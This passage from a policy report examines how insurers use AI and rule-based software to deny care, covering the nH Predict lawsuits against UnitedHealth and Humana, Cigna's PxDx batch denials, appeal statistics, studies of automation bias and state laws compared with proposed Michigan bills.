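The plaintiffs also say UnitedHealth knew that nH Predict had a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, explains that this widely repeated number is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. It does not come from a test of the model. Potter criticizes the insurance industry, so he has no obvious reason to play the figure down. The plaintiffs offer even the reversal rate only "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but can't yet prove.

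Even if the reversal rate is correct, it covers only the denials that patients appealed, so it isn't an error rate. Suppose the model makes estimates for 10,000 patients and the insurer stops covering care for 1,000 of them. If 100 appeal and 90 win, the reversal rate is 90%, but the reversals amount to 9% of the denials and 0.9% of the model's estimates. The 900 patients who didn't appeal might have had equally good cases or much worse ones.

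The American Medical Association's *Model act on insurer's use of AI* (2025), a presentation to state legislators, cites KFF figures for prior authorization in Medicare Advantage in 2023. Appeals overturned 81.7% of the denials that patients or doctors challenged, whether or not AI was involved. That figure and the 90% cover somewhat different kinds of appeal, but they are close enough that a 90% reversal rate would not by itself show that nH Predict is unusually bad.

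The plaintiffs' histories fit the 90% figure poorly. Of the first five patients in the complaint, Glennette Kell and Darlene Buckner each won an appeal. Lokken, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry lost theirs, and an independent organization reviewed Clemens's and Perry's cases. The lost appeals don't prove that the denials were right. Clemens fell three days after going home, and doctors soon found a severe brain bleed. The five patients also aren't a fair sample, since patients who win their appeals have less reason to sue.

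The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth counted on only about 0.2% of patients appealing. That figure is from KFF's 2021 data on individual policies sold through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not from Medicare Advantage. KFF's appeal rate for prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage is 11.7%, almost 60 times as high. The plaintiffs' broader point still holds, because most patients don't appeal.

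### UnitedHealth's answer

UnitedHealth says physicians make every denial. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps staff and families plan for a patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care.

The company says a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, follows the patient's stay and may approve more days but can't refuse them. If the coordinator can't establish that the care is medically necessary, the case goes to a physician called a medical director. According to the company, the medical director applies Medicare's criteria to the patient's records without relying on nH Predict. About 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors work for naviHealth.

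But UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care. The software could therefore affect denials even if the physician who makes them never sees its estimate. Suppose the model projects a 14-day stay, the coordinator schedules a review for day 12, and the physician ends coverage that day. If the model had projected 25 days, the coordinator might have waited until day 20, and the same patient would have had eight more days of care.

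UnitedHealth says coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgment. Records of the model's projections and the review dates could show how often coordinators depart from the model.

UnitedHealth's position may have shifted. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) records that UnitedHealth "denies any use of nH Predict", but a year later the company was describing several uses. The judge may instead have shortened a narrower denial, that UnitedHealth did not use the tool to decide coverage.

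Buckner's case shows how little a patient can find out about a denial. UnitedHealth refused to authorize rehabilitation or nursing care for her after heart surgery in November 2023. She blames nH Predict, but UnitedHealth says its coordinators had stopped using the tool for prior authorization in May 2023. According to the plaintiffs, patients and doctors who asked for nH Predict reports were told that the information was proprietary.

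Other insurers give similar assurances. KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* reports that Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, told members of Congress that AI is "never used for a denial". Cigna faces its own lawsuit over doctors who allegedly signed off on denials in batches.

### What the Lokken case can settle

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealth had promised in its coverage documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions. The surviving claims depend on whether the company kept that promise.

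Tunheim dismissed the other claims because federal Medicare rules already govern how these plans decide coverage. To rule on the insurance bad-faith claim, for example, the court would have had to judge whether using nH Predict was reasonable. The plaintiffs could therefore win on the remaining claims without proving that any denial was medically wrong, and the court may never decide how accurate the model is.

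*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) proposes, as one measure of damages, the extra premium that members paid for a plan whose claims review was not what UnitedHealth had promised. By this measure, a member could have overpaid even if the physician's decision was correct.

Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's four-level appeal process before suing. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that neared the end of the process so that no one could finish it. Kell's experience fits the first allegation, since her second denial arrived the day before the independent reviewer reversed her first. But a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that UnitedHealth did any of this.

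The plaintiffs now have access to much better evidence. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents analyzing nH Predict, along with performance reviews and pay data for the coordinators and medical directors. Some categories go back to January 2017, before UnitedHealth used the tool. The law firm expects these documents to stay out of public view, so outsiders may learn only what the parties disclose in court filings or at trial.

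That could take a long time. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent a nationwide class, and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September gave the plaintiffs another month for their expert evidence and told both sides to propose extensions to the other deadlines. It also let UnitedHealth amend its answer to add a defense based on the "filed rate" doctrine, which can block damages claims over prices filed with a regulator.

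### The suit against Humana

Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, faces a similar class action in Kentucky. *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) accuses it of using nH Predict "in place of real doctors". McKnight's reported that Humana called the claims false and argued that patients had to finish Medicare's appeal process before going to court.

In August 2025 Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings allowed claims against Humana to proceed for fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and breach of good faith, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025). Tunheim, by contrast, had dismissed the unjust enrichment claim against UnitedHealth. The Humana case is also moving slowly. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026), from July, notes that the plaintiffs needed more time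 than their June deadline allowed to seek class status.

The second lawsuit, against Humana, adds only limited independent support to the first, against UnitedHealth, because JD Supra's summary of the Humana complaint contains the same 90% success rate on appeal and the same 0.2% of patients appealing. Humana's internal records could eventually provide separate evidence, particularly if its staff used the model differently from UnitedHealth's staff.

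### Denials before and after naviHealth

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in October 2024 on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle requests for care after a hospital stay. According to ArentFox Schiff's summary, the subcommittee found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

This is better evidence than a reversal rate because it compares the same insurer before and after a change. But naviHealth supplied its own coordinators, physicians and procedures as well as a model, and an insurer could double its denials by hiring stricter reviewers without any software. The pandemic also began within a year, which may have changed which patients needed nursing care and for how long.

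Comparing denials across types of facilities could help separate these causes. UnitedHealth says naviHealth also reviews stays in inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals, but does not use nH Predict for them. If denials rose mainly in nursing facilities, the model would be a more likely cause, while naviHealth's general approach would be more likely if they rose just as much everywhere. UnitedHealth objected to handing over records on the other facilities, calling them irrelevant because it didn't use the tool there, but the records would be a useful comparison for that same reason.

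Even if the model clearly caused a rise in denials, that would not show that the additional denials were wrong. Medicare covers a nursing facility stay only if the patient needs skilled care every day and can't practically get it elsewhere. Before 2019, UnitedHealth may have been paying for some stays that did not meet this standard. Someone would have to review the patients' records to determine whether the additional denials were wrong.

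The Labor Department's case over bulk denials may not have involved AI. It settled without a court finding, so it is evidence only of what the department believed it could prove. If the allegations were right, the harm came from skipping individual review, whatever software the claims administrator used.

### What the appeal figures can show

The KFF figures for Medicare Advantage cover many insurers, so they don't depend on one company's conduct. For every 1,000 prior authorization denials in 2023, patients and doctors appealed about 117 and won about 96. Nobody appealed the other 883 or so, so the appeals don't show whether those denials were correct.

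How many of the 1,000 denials would an appeal have reversed if everyone had appealed? The answer depends almost entirely on the 883.

| Share of the 883 untested denials that an appeal would reverse | Reversals out of 1,000 denials |
|---|---|
| None | 96 (10%) |
| A quarter | 317 (32%) |
| Half | 538 (54%) |
| 81.7%, as in the actual appeals | 817 (82%) |
| All | 979 (98%) |

Neither extreme is plausible, but the figures alone can't narrow the range. In an American Medical Association survey, only 20% of physicians said they always appeal a denial. Their reasons for not appealing included the outcome they expected, a lack of resources and the urgency of the care. Unappealed denials are weaker cases for reversal than appealed ones if doctors skip the appeals they expect to lose, but they could be just as strong if doctors skip appeals because the office is short of staff or the patient can't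 wait.

Potter puts the number of prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage in 2023 at 3.2 million. At the same rates of appeal and success, patients and doctors would have won about 306,000 appeals and left about 2.8 million denials unchallenged.

A reversal also doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake. If the woman with back pain sends her missing therapy records with her appeal, the insurer may approve the scan even though its denial was reasonable given the records it had. An insurer might also approve a weak appeal because fighting it would cost more than the care. In both cases, the reversal rate would overstate the number of bad decisions, although the patient's care would still be delayed.

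Reversal rates vary widely between insurers and markets. CareSource's 2025 figures suggest that about 30% of appeals succeeded in its Michigan marketplace plans. In Pennsylvania's individual market, nearly half did. These figures and KFF's don't separate denials that involved AI from those that didn't. A high reversal rate is a good reason to examine how an insurer makes decisions, but regulators can't tell from it whether to look at the software, the staff or the medical criteria.

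### What doctors believe

The American Medical Association reports that 61% of physicians are concerned that AI increases, or will increase, prior authorization denials. KLRD, the Kansas Legislature's research department, dates the survey to 2024 and says the physicians were concerned that AI "is increasing" denials. That wording leaves out physicians who were worried only about future increases.

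The 61% figure measures opinion. In the association's survey, 75% of physicians said that denials had risen over the previous five years. Physicians can notice such a rise in their own practices, but they have little way of knowing whether AI caused it, since fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI. A doctor who receives more denials while reading about AI in insurance could reasonably but wrongly connect the two.

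### Studies of bias, and a comparison that would help

Research on health algorithms shows that a model can be systematically wrong without anyone intending it. KFF describes a study of algorithms that used patients' health care costs as a measure of their medical needs. The algorithms greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients compared with white patients. Black patients often have lower costs because they have less access to care, and the algorithms treated lower spending as a sign of better health.

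An insurer's model could make the same kind of mistake. If one group of patients had left rehabilitation early because they couldn't afford to stay, a model trained on their records might predict that similar patients need fewer days. The study does not show that this has happened in coverage decisions, but it is a good reason to check a model's results by race and income. In the NAIC survey, a quarter of the companies that answered did not test their algorithms' outcomes for bias.

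The lawsuits, the Senate findings and the appeal figures lack a comparison of similar requests decided with and without AI. An insurer could make this comparison by randomly assigning requests to reviewers who use AI and reviewers who don't. Independent physicians would check a sample of decisions from each group, including denials that nobody appealed. They would also need to look at delays, because when AI sets a request aside for review, the wait can harm the patient even if the plan eventually approves the request.

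The comparison would have to count wrongful denials per request, not just the share of denials that were wrong. Suppose reviewers without AI deny 80 of 1,000 requests, 20 of them wrongly, and reviewers with AI deny 40, 15 of them wrongly. The share of denials that are wrong rises from 25% to 37.5%, which would look bad in a lawsuit, but five fewer patients are wrongly refused care. AI could just as easily increase the number of patients wrongly refused care.

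The results would apply only to the type of software tested. Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, has stressed that its tool is not generative AI, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. A language model that summarizes records fails in different ways from a model that predicts the length of a stay. Knowing how accurate nH Predict is would therefore not help much in judging whether a physician can trust an AI summary of the woman's therapy notes.

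## Does a human decision protect patients, and what would a ban cost?

Michigan's 2022 prior authorization law, the federal rule for Medicare Advantage and UnitedHealth's defense of nH Predict all depend on a professional making the final decision to deny care. Rheingans's bills restrict the software instead and don't require anyone to look at the claim. Which approach works better depends on what professionals do before they sign a denial and what insurers would do without the software.

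### Why a person should decide

Patients differ in ways that written criteria don't anticipate. Suppose the woman with back pain stopped physical therapy after four weeks because the exercises made her leg numb. She fails the six-week rule, but a doctor who read her notes would see a reason to scan her sooner. The Minnesota House of Representatives' *Panel hears bill to ban AI denials of health insurance prior authorizations* reports that Alex Falconer, who sponsored the bill, made this argument at a February 2026 hearing. He said that algorithms can strip away what medical professionals understand beyond the data. That is true of fixed rules, but a good language model would probably detect the numb leg, so the argument has weakened as the software has improved.

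Two other arguments for a human decision don't depend on how accurate the software is. A physician can lose their license and may have to explain a denial under oath. The patient's doctor can also call a physician and argue, which Mukkamala seemed to miss being able to do when he described having AI on the other side. The Minnesota Medical Association wants the reviewer to come from the same or a similar specialty, which would make that call more useful.

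All three arguments assume that the physician examines the case.

### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, has a claims system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, that uses a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses Cigna accepts as a reason for each. When a claim arrives after the care, software checks its codes against the list. Cigna can pay automatically if they match; otherwise, the claim goes to a Cigna medical director, a physician who can sign a denial on medical grounds.

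In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that these physicians signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of physicians' time in total. At five minutes per claim, the same work would have taken nearly 80 doctors working full time for the two months.

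Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. But the records also show that one physician denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. A physician who did nothing else for eight hours a day over 40 working days would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after patients receive care, so they don't stop anyone from getting it. In Danas and Tishyevich's *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side set out its case, Cigna says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. This defense has some merit, because if a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a reviewer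 can quickly see that the code on the claim isn't one of them.

A code may not show why the doctor ordered the test. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna physician upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although it would have been hard to document one without a test. An independent reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test. The second physician had apparently looked at van Terheyden's records and still gave a bad reason, so human review of his individual case was not enough to protect him.

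PxDx also made some small claims worth denying. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. Its staff estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which involves a nurse and a medical director, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. At that price, Cigna would have lost money by reviewing the nerve tests properly. A law requiring real review would therefore protect patients with small claims partly by making those claims too expensive to deny, but insurers would also pay for some tests that patients didn't need.

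A Michigan patient in van Terheyden's position might get no help from current law or from House Bill 4536. PxDx reviews claims after care has been given. The state's physician requirement doesn't cover such reviews, and the bill covers them only if they use AI. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", and a spokesperson told KFF Health News that the company's process for denying claims "is not powered by AI". PxDx uses a list of matching codes, which is a fixed rule. If a court decided that fixed rules are not AI, Cigna could keep using PxDx in Michigan as it does now.

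### What the courts have said about PxDx

Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits but let some of them pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and for violating California's unfair competition law.

The plaintiffs' health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) says an insurer can't keep that promise by letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also doubted that a physician could oversee anything in 1.2 seconds. As in the UnitedHealth case, a ruling on a motion to dismiss doesn't establish that the insurer decided claims this way.

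The ruling doesn't bind Michigan's courts, but they could apply the same reasoning to the physician requirement in the state's 2022 law. If they did, an insurer whose physicians merely clicked through a model's recommendations would already be breaking that law.

The case is far from trial. Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, reports that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that the two sides were sharing witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask for class status. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

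### Automation bias

If the allegations are true, Cigna's physicians had no time to disagree with the software. Reviewers who do have time may still accept software's suggestions too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, that tested whether AI errors worsen physicians' diagnostic reasoning. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically and knew that it makes mistakes. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and was free to use or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage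 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the physicians lost about 28 points on those cases.

An experiment with 27 radiologists found a much larger effect. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when the suggested rating was right and 46% when it was wrong.

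*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, reports that people defer more to answers that are harder to check. This is worrying for AI summaries, because checking a summary of forty pages of notes means reading all forty. The review also reports that explanations from the software don't reliably help and can make people trust wrong answers more.

Reviewers' distrust of AI may not be enough to protect patients either. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes a hiring experiment in which participants followed a biased model's racial preference up to 90% of the time. Even those who rated the AI as poor shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions.

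A study of real loan decisions is more encouraging. In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026), a researcher explains that loan officers improved on an already accurate algorithm by correcting a few of its errors and otherwise leaving it alone. So people can improve on good software, at least when they know what kind of mistake to look for.

None of these experiments tested insurers' reviewers, and the planted errors were probably more common than errors in a working product. Rarer errors would harm fewer patients, but they might also make reviewers less watchful. Managers at an insurer may also pressure reviewers to follow the software, as Mello and colleagues warn and the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case allege. The mammogram results suggest that a human check could catch between a fifth and a half of the software's mistakes. That is well worth having, but it is probably much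 less than people expect when an insurer tells them that a doctor makes every denial.

Laws rarely address this problem. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen requires a human to sign off on AI decisions but doesn't specify how much review is enough. One remedy would be to make reviewers record their own view before they see the software's output.

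### Faster approvals and the insurers' pledge

The most common objection to restricting AI is that patients would wait longer for approvals. Insurers pledged in June 2025 to speed up approvals, and the signatories now cover 270 million Americans, according to AJMC's *FAQ* (2026). The June 2026 list of signatories included Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan and CareSource but not Priority Health or Health Alliance Plan.

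The main target is to give at least 80% of approvals in real time in 2027. Insurers told state regulators in August 2025 that the figure was about 20%, according to Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards*. The target covers only approved requests that the doctor's office sent electronically with all the necessary records.

Insurers report that doctors still send 45% of medical requests by phone, mail or fax, and that plans approve 97% of medical requests. At those rates, about 550 of every 1,000 requests arrive electronically, and plans approve about 534 of those. Even if all 534 came with complete records, insurers could meet the target by answering 427 of them in real time, or 43% of the 1,000.

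Insurers have reported some progress, but not on this target. AHIP and BCBSA's *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), a presentation by two insurance trade groups, estimates that participating plans' changes will cut prior authorizations by about 11% in 2026. SmartBrief's *AHIP26* (2026) puts the reduction at about 6.5 million. HealthExec's *Insurance industry boasts 11% reduction in prior authorizations since 2025 reform rollout* pointed out that the insurers' update didn't give the current share of real-time approvals. The update also didn't make clear whether insurers were denying less care. In an American Medical Association survey of 1,000 physicians, only a third expected the pledge to make a meaningful difference.

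The trade groups' promise about AI is also narrower than its slide heading, "AI Limited to Approvals", suggests. It commits insurers to having a licensed clinician review every prior authorization denial made on clinical grounds, but a model could still recommend those denials. The commitment doesn't cover claims for care patients have already had, so Cigna could sign the pledge, as it did, without changing PxDx. The National Health Law Program objects in *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* that parts of the pledge restate existing duties and others depend entirely on voluntary compliance.

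### Higher costs and weaker fraud control

A ban would also make claims more expensive to process, though perhaps by less than insurers suggest. Healthcare Economist (2026) reports that AI has mostly automated the simplest prior authorization cases, which were already the cheapest. The cost per request is falling, but the number of back-and-forth exchanges is rising, and the price of the AI may cancel some or all of the savings. One person described AI tools "flooding the system" with questions, so the review queue keeps growing.

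Rheingans's bills could make that imbalance worse. Clinics could keep using AI to write requests and appeals, while insurers would need people to answer any they might deny. Insurers would then have to hire more reviewers, take longer to respond, or approve more of what doctors request. Patients would welcome more approvals at first, but those approvals could raise their premiums.

Fraud control is harder to protect from a ban, because a fraud model is useful mainly when it stops a payment. The bills would let an insurer use AI to pay a claim quickly but not to hold it. The insurer could pay first and try to recover the money later, but a fraudulent clinic may have closed by then. Fixed rules would still catch familiar schemes, if the law didn't count them as AI. An exception could prevent most of these losses if it let a model flag a claim and gave an investigator a few days to decide whether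 to hold it.

### Could approvals stay automatic?

Supporters of a ban can answer the objection about speed by noting that insurers could still approve requests automatically. Minnesota's nonprofit insurers seemed to accept this. Their representative, Dan Endreson, told legislators they appreciated that Falconer's bill applied only to denials, because plans could keep using AI to get to a "yes" quickly. But Falconer's bill would stop insurers from using AI to make the adverse determination, whereas Rheingans's bills, on the broad reading, would forbid any denial that followed a review involving AI.

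That difference matters because a model that approves some requests also selects the ones that may be denied. Suppose a model approves 800 of 1,000 requests at once and sends the other 200 to physicians. Every denial will come from those 200. Even if the physicians never see the model's estimates, they get a hint of them from knowing that it didn't approve these requests. And if the model approves fewer requests from clinics with untidy records, those clinics' patients will face most of the delays and most of the risk of denial.

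The 200 patients may still be better off than they would be without the model. If the insurer's physicians can review 100 requests a day, the last of 200 patients waits two days, while the last of 1,000 would wait ten. That advantage disappears if the insurer cuts its reviewing staff by four-fifths because it has the model.

An insurer could make the hint less useful by mixing in 100 randomly chosen requests that the model would have approved. The physicians couldn't tell which requests these were, and the insurer would learn how often physicians deny such requests. But those 100 patients would wait longer than necessary.

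On the broad reading of the bills, the insurer would break the law if it denied any of the 200 requests. It could approve them all, which is unlikely, or switch off the model and put all 1,000 requests back in the queue. Automatic approvals would remain legal, but an insurer might decide they weren't worth the risk.

As a compromise, Mello and colleagues at Stanford propose requiring insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses complex ones without an AI-written summary of the file. Insurers could still get through the queue faster, but reviewers would have to read the woman's therapy notes themselves. Mello's team accepts that insurers would save less time this way.

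### Disclosure, human decision, audit or ban

The four remedies that legislators usually consider would deal with different problems.

| Problem | Disclosure | Human decision | Audit | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians sign a fixed rule's denials in bulk | Misses it if the rule isn't AI | Prevents it if the law defines review | Detects it by counting denials per physician | Misses it if the rule isn't AI |
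| An AI summary leaves out a patient's therapy | Helps her spot it if she gets the summary | Prevents harm if the reviewer reads the records | Detects it in a sample of files | Prevents harm only on the broad reading |
| A model approves too few requests from one group | Doesn't show a patient the pattern | Corrects some cases but misses the pattern | Detects it by comparing groups | Leaves the sorting in place on the narrow reading |
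| A physician working without AI wrongly denies care | No effect | No effect | Detects it if the audit covers all denials | No effect |

The PxDx lawsuit shows that disclosure alone may achieve little. Randall Rentsch, one of the plaintiffs, received a letter indicating that PxDx had reviewed his claims, but says he learned what that meant only from ProPublica's article. Still, the letters were useful as records. Three of the six plaintiffs couldn't pursue their legal claims about PxDx because Cigna said it sends a separate letter with every PxDx denial and had sent them none.

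Published statistics have a similar weakness. Insurers in federal programs must now report how often they deny prior authorization, but the figures combine all services and omit the reasons for denials, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Insurers have cut prior auth requirements by 11%*.

A rule requiring a human decision works only if it specifies what the human must do. A Florida House bill tried to do this by listing the reviewer's duties and requiring insurers to keep records. Without such requirements, an insurer can comply by having someone sign the denial. A ban, if read broadly, is harder to evade because a physician's signature wouldn't make an AI-assisted denial lawful, but enforcing it would still require a way to detect violations.

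An audit can find problems that no single patient or reviewer would notice, including bad decisions by people, but it usually finds them after the harm is done, and it needs skilled staff. Mello and colleagues mention one large insurer with 1,000 AI tools, far too many for close oversight. Regulators could begin with a simpler check, counting the denials each physician signs. Cigna already sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had cleared, and an examiner who saw 121,000 denials under one doctor's name could have spotted a problem without understanding the software. If Michigan required a physician to review the records before any medical denial, including denials after care, and made insurers report these counts, it could act against a system like PxDx without defining AI.

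## How do other states regulate AI in coverage decisions?

By April 2026, nine states had laws specifically on AI in coverage decisions: Alabama, California, Illinois, Indiana, Maryland, Nebraska, Texas, Utah and Washington. The list comes from DHInsights' *States are circling common regulatory approaches for AI in prior authorization* (2026), which draws on KFF's count. Georgia joined them in May. Arizona passed a law with a similar purpose in 2025, but its text never mentions AI, which is probably why it isn't on the list.

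Both parties have supported these laws. The Texas Senate passed its bill 30 to 0, and the Maryland Senate passed its own 47 to 0, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Health Insurance* (2025), the bill's official history. Most of the laws restrict denials but let insurers approve care with AI. They differ in how far a professional may rely on software before denying care, and in how much regulators and patients can find out. All of them face the same federal limits as House Bill 4536 on regulating self-funded employer plans.

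### California and Maryland set duties for the software

California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which has applied since 1 January 2025, covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that an insurer uses in utilization review based at least partly on medical necessity. The tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

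That last requirement would help the woman with back pain. If a California reviewer read only an AI summary that left out her physical therapy, they would have trouble showing they had considered her history. Michigan's 2022 law doesn't specify what the physician who makes the first decision must consider.

California's law covers algorithms and other software as well as AI, so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its program only applies fixed rules. The law covers reviews before and after care. Cigna's physicians would seem to violate the law if they used PxDx to deny California claims on medical grounds without opening patients' files, whereas the Michigan bills might not apply to PxDx.

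The law also sets standards for the tools. A tool must use the patient's own clinical information and can't base its determination solely on group data. This may restrict length-of-stay models less than it seems to. nH Predict compares a patient with millions of earlier ones, but it also uses the patient's own diagnosis and physical function, so an insurer could argue that it complies with the rule on group data. A tool also must not "directly or indirectly cause harm" to a patient. This is very demanding if a regulator takes it literally, since even a correct request for more records can delay urgent care.

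California's ban on using AI to deny care has no "sole means" qualifier, although KLRD describes it as having one. The law probably allows automatic approvals. One sentence allows only licensed professionals to make "a determination of medical necessity", which could be read to forbid automatic approvals, but elsewhere the law lets a plan's staff approve requests and reserves only denials and modifications for professionals.

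Maryland's law, in force since 1 October 2025, copies California's definition of AI and most of its duties. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) requires insurers to review their tools at least once a quarter, while California requires only periodic reviews. Maryland's ban is also shorter and broader. A tool "may not deny, delay or modify health care services", whether or not the reason is medical necessity. But the section applies to companies that use software for utilization review, so a court might limit the ban to those decisions.

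Maryland's ban on denials by software may have changed little. In Kwei's *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials*, an official at the state's insurance regulator points out that only physicians could make adverse decisions there long before the AI law. The physician, or one member of a review panel, must be board certified or board eligible in the specialty concerned and know the treatment from clinical experience. A new reporting requirement was probably more important. Insurers already sent the regulator quarterly figures on their denials, and they must now indicate whether they used AI or other software to make those decisions.

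### How much help from AI is too much?

Nebraska is more permissive. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) prohibits using an AI-based algorithm as the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care on medical grounds. On its own, this provision would allow a model to recommend every denial, as long as a person agreed with each one.

Other parts of the Nebraska act make this harder. A physician must make every prior authorization denial, unless a non-physician requested the care, in which case a professional in a similar field may decide. The patient's provider can ask to discuss a medical denial with the person responsible for it. Insurers' review companies can't be paid by the number of denials, and they can't reward or punish reviewers for how many they issue. A target for the length of nursing facility stays, like the one alleged in the UnitedHealth case, might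 not break this rule, because it isn't a target for denials.

Nebraska also has the broadest disclosure requirement of the five 2024 and 2025 statutes compared below. A company that reviews care must tell the state, its network providers, its enrollees and the public if it uses AI. A general statement is enough, so the woman with back pain would know that the company used AI but not whether AI played any part in refusing her scan.

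Michigan's phrase "based on a review using artificial intelligence" leaves open how large a role AI must play in a denial for the rule to apply. Texas legislators considered three answers to that question. As introduced, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* would have barred AI only as the sole basis for a denial. A later version would have barred even using an automated system to "suggest", "recommend" or "assist in making" an adverse determination. The final act prohibits companies that do utilization review from letting an automated system make an adverse determination, whether "wholly or partly".

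Texas legislators dropped "assist," which suggests that they wanted to let physicians use tools such as AI summaries. They also removed "support" from the definition of an automated decision system. The law is harder to apply when a physician adopts a model's recommendation to deny care. The insurer would argue that the physician alone made the decision, and the patient's lawyer would argue that the model partly made it.

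Texas expressly allows AI for administrative support and fraud detection. An insurer there could therefore lawfully use a model to hold a suspicious claim for three weeks, which is the use of AI that Michigan's bills most clearly forbid. Texas insurers can also automate approvals, because an approval isn't an adverse determination. KLRD's summary overstates the act's limits when it says insurers may use AI only for administrative support and fraud detection.

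### Arizona wrote AI out of its law

Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually before the insurer refuses care or payment on medical grounds. The director must use independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source", which could be an AI model, a nurse or a list of billing codes.

The Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* (2025) presents Arizona's law as an AI law, even though the law doesn't mention AI. The association had reason to, since it proposed the bill and an earlier version banned AI denials. Leaving AI out avoids having to prove that AI was involved or decide whether fixed rules count as AI. The law also covers both prior authorization and claims for care already given. A physician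 who signed PxDx denials in batches would have difficulty complying.

The act offers less protection against a bad summary. A medical director could read a summary that omits the woman's therapy, exercise independent judgment on incomplete facts and arguably comply, because a summary isn't a recommendation. The act also gives the regulator no new way to check how directors reach their decisions.

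### How the Michigan bills compare

The table compares these five statutes with Rheingans's two bills. Where it lists no specific penalty, a state's general insurance penalties may still apply.

| Law or bill | Human decision | Disclosure | Audit | Definition of AI | Penalty | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
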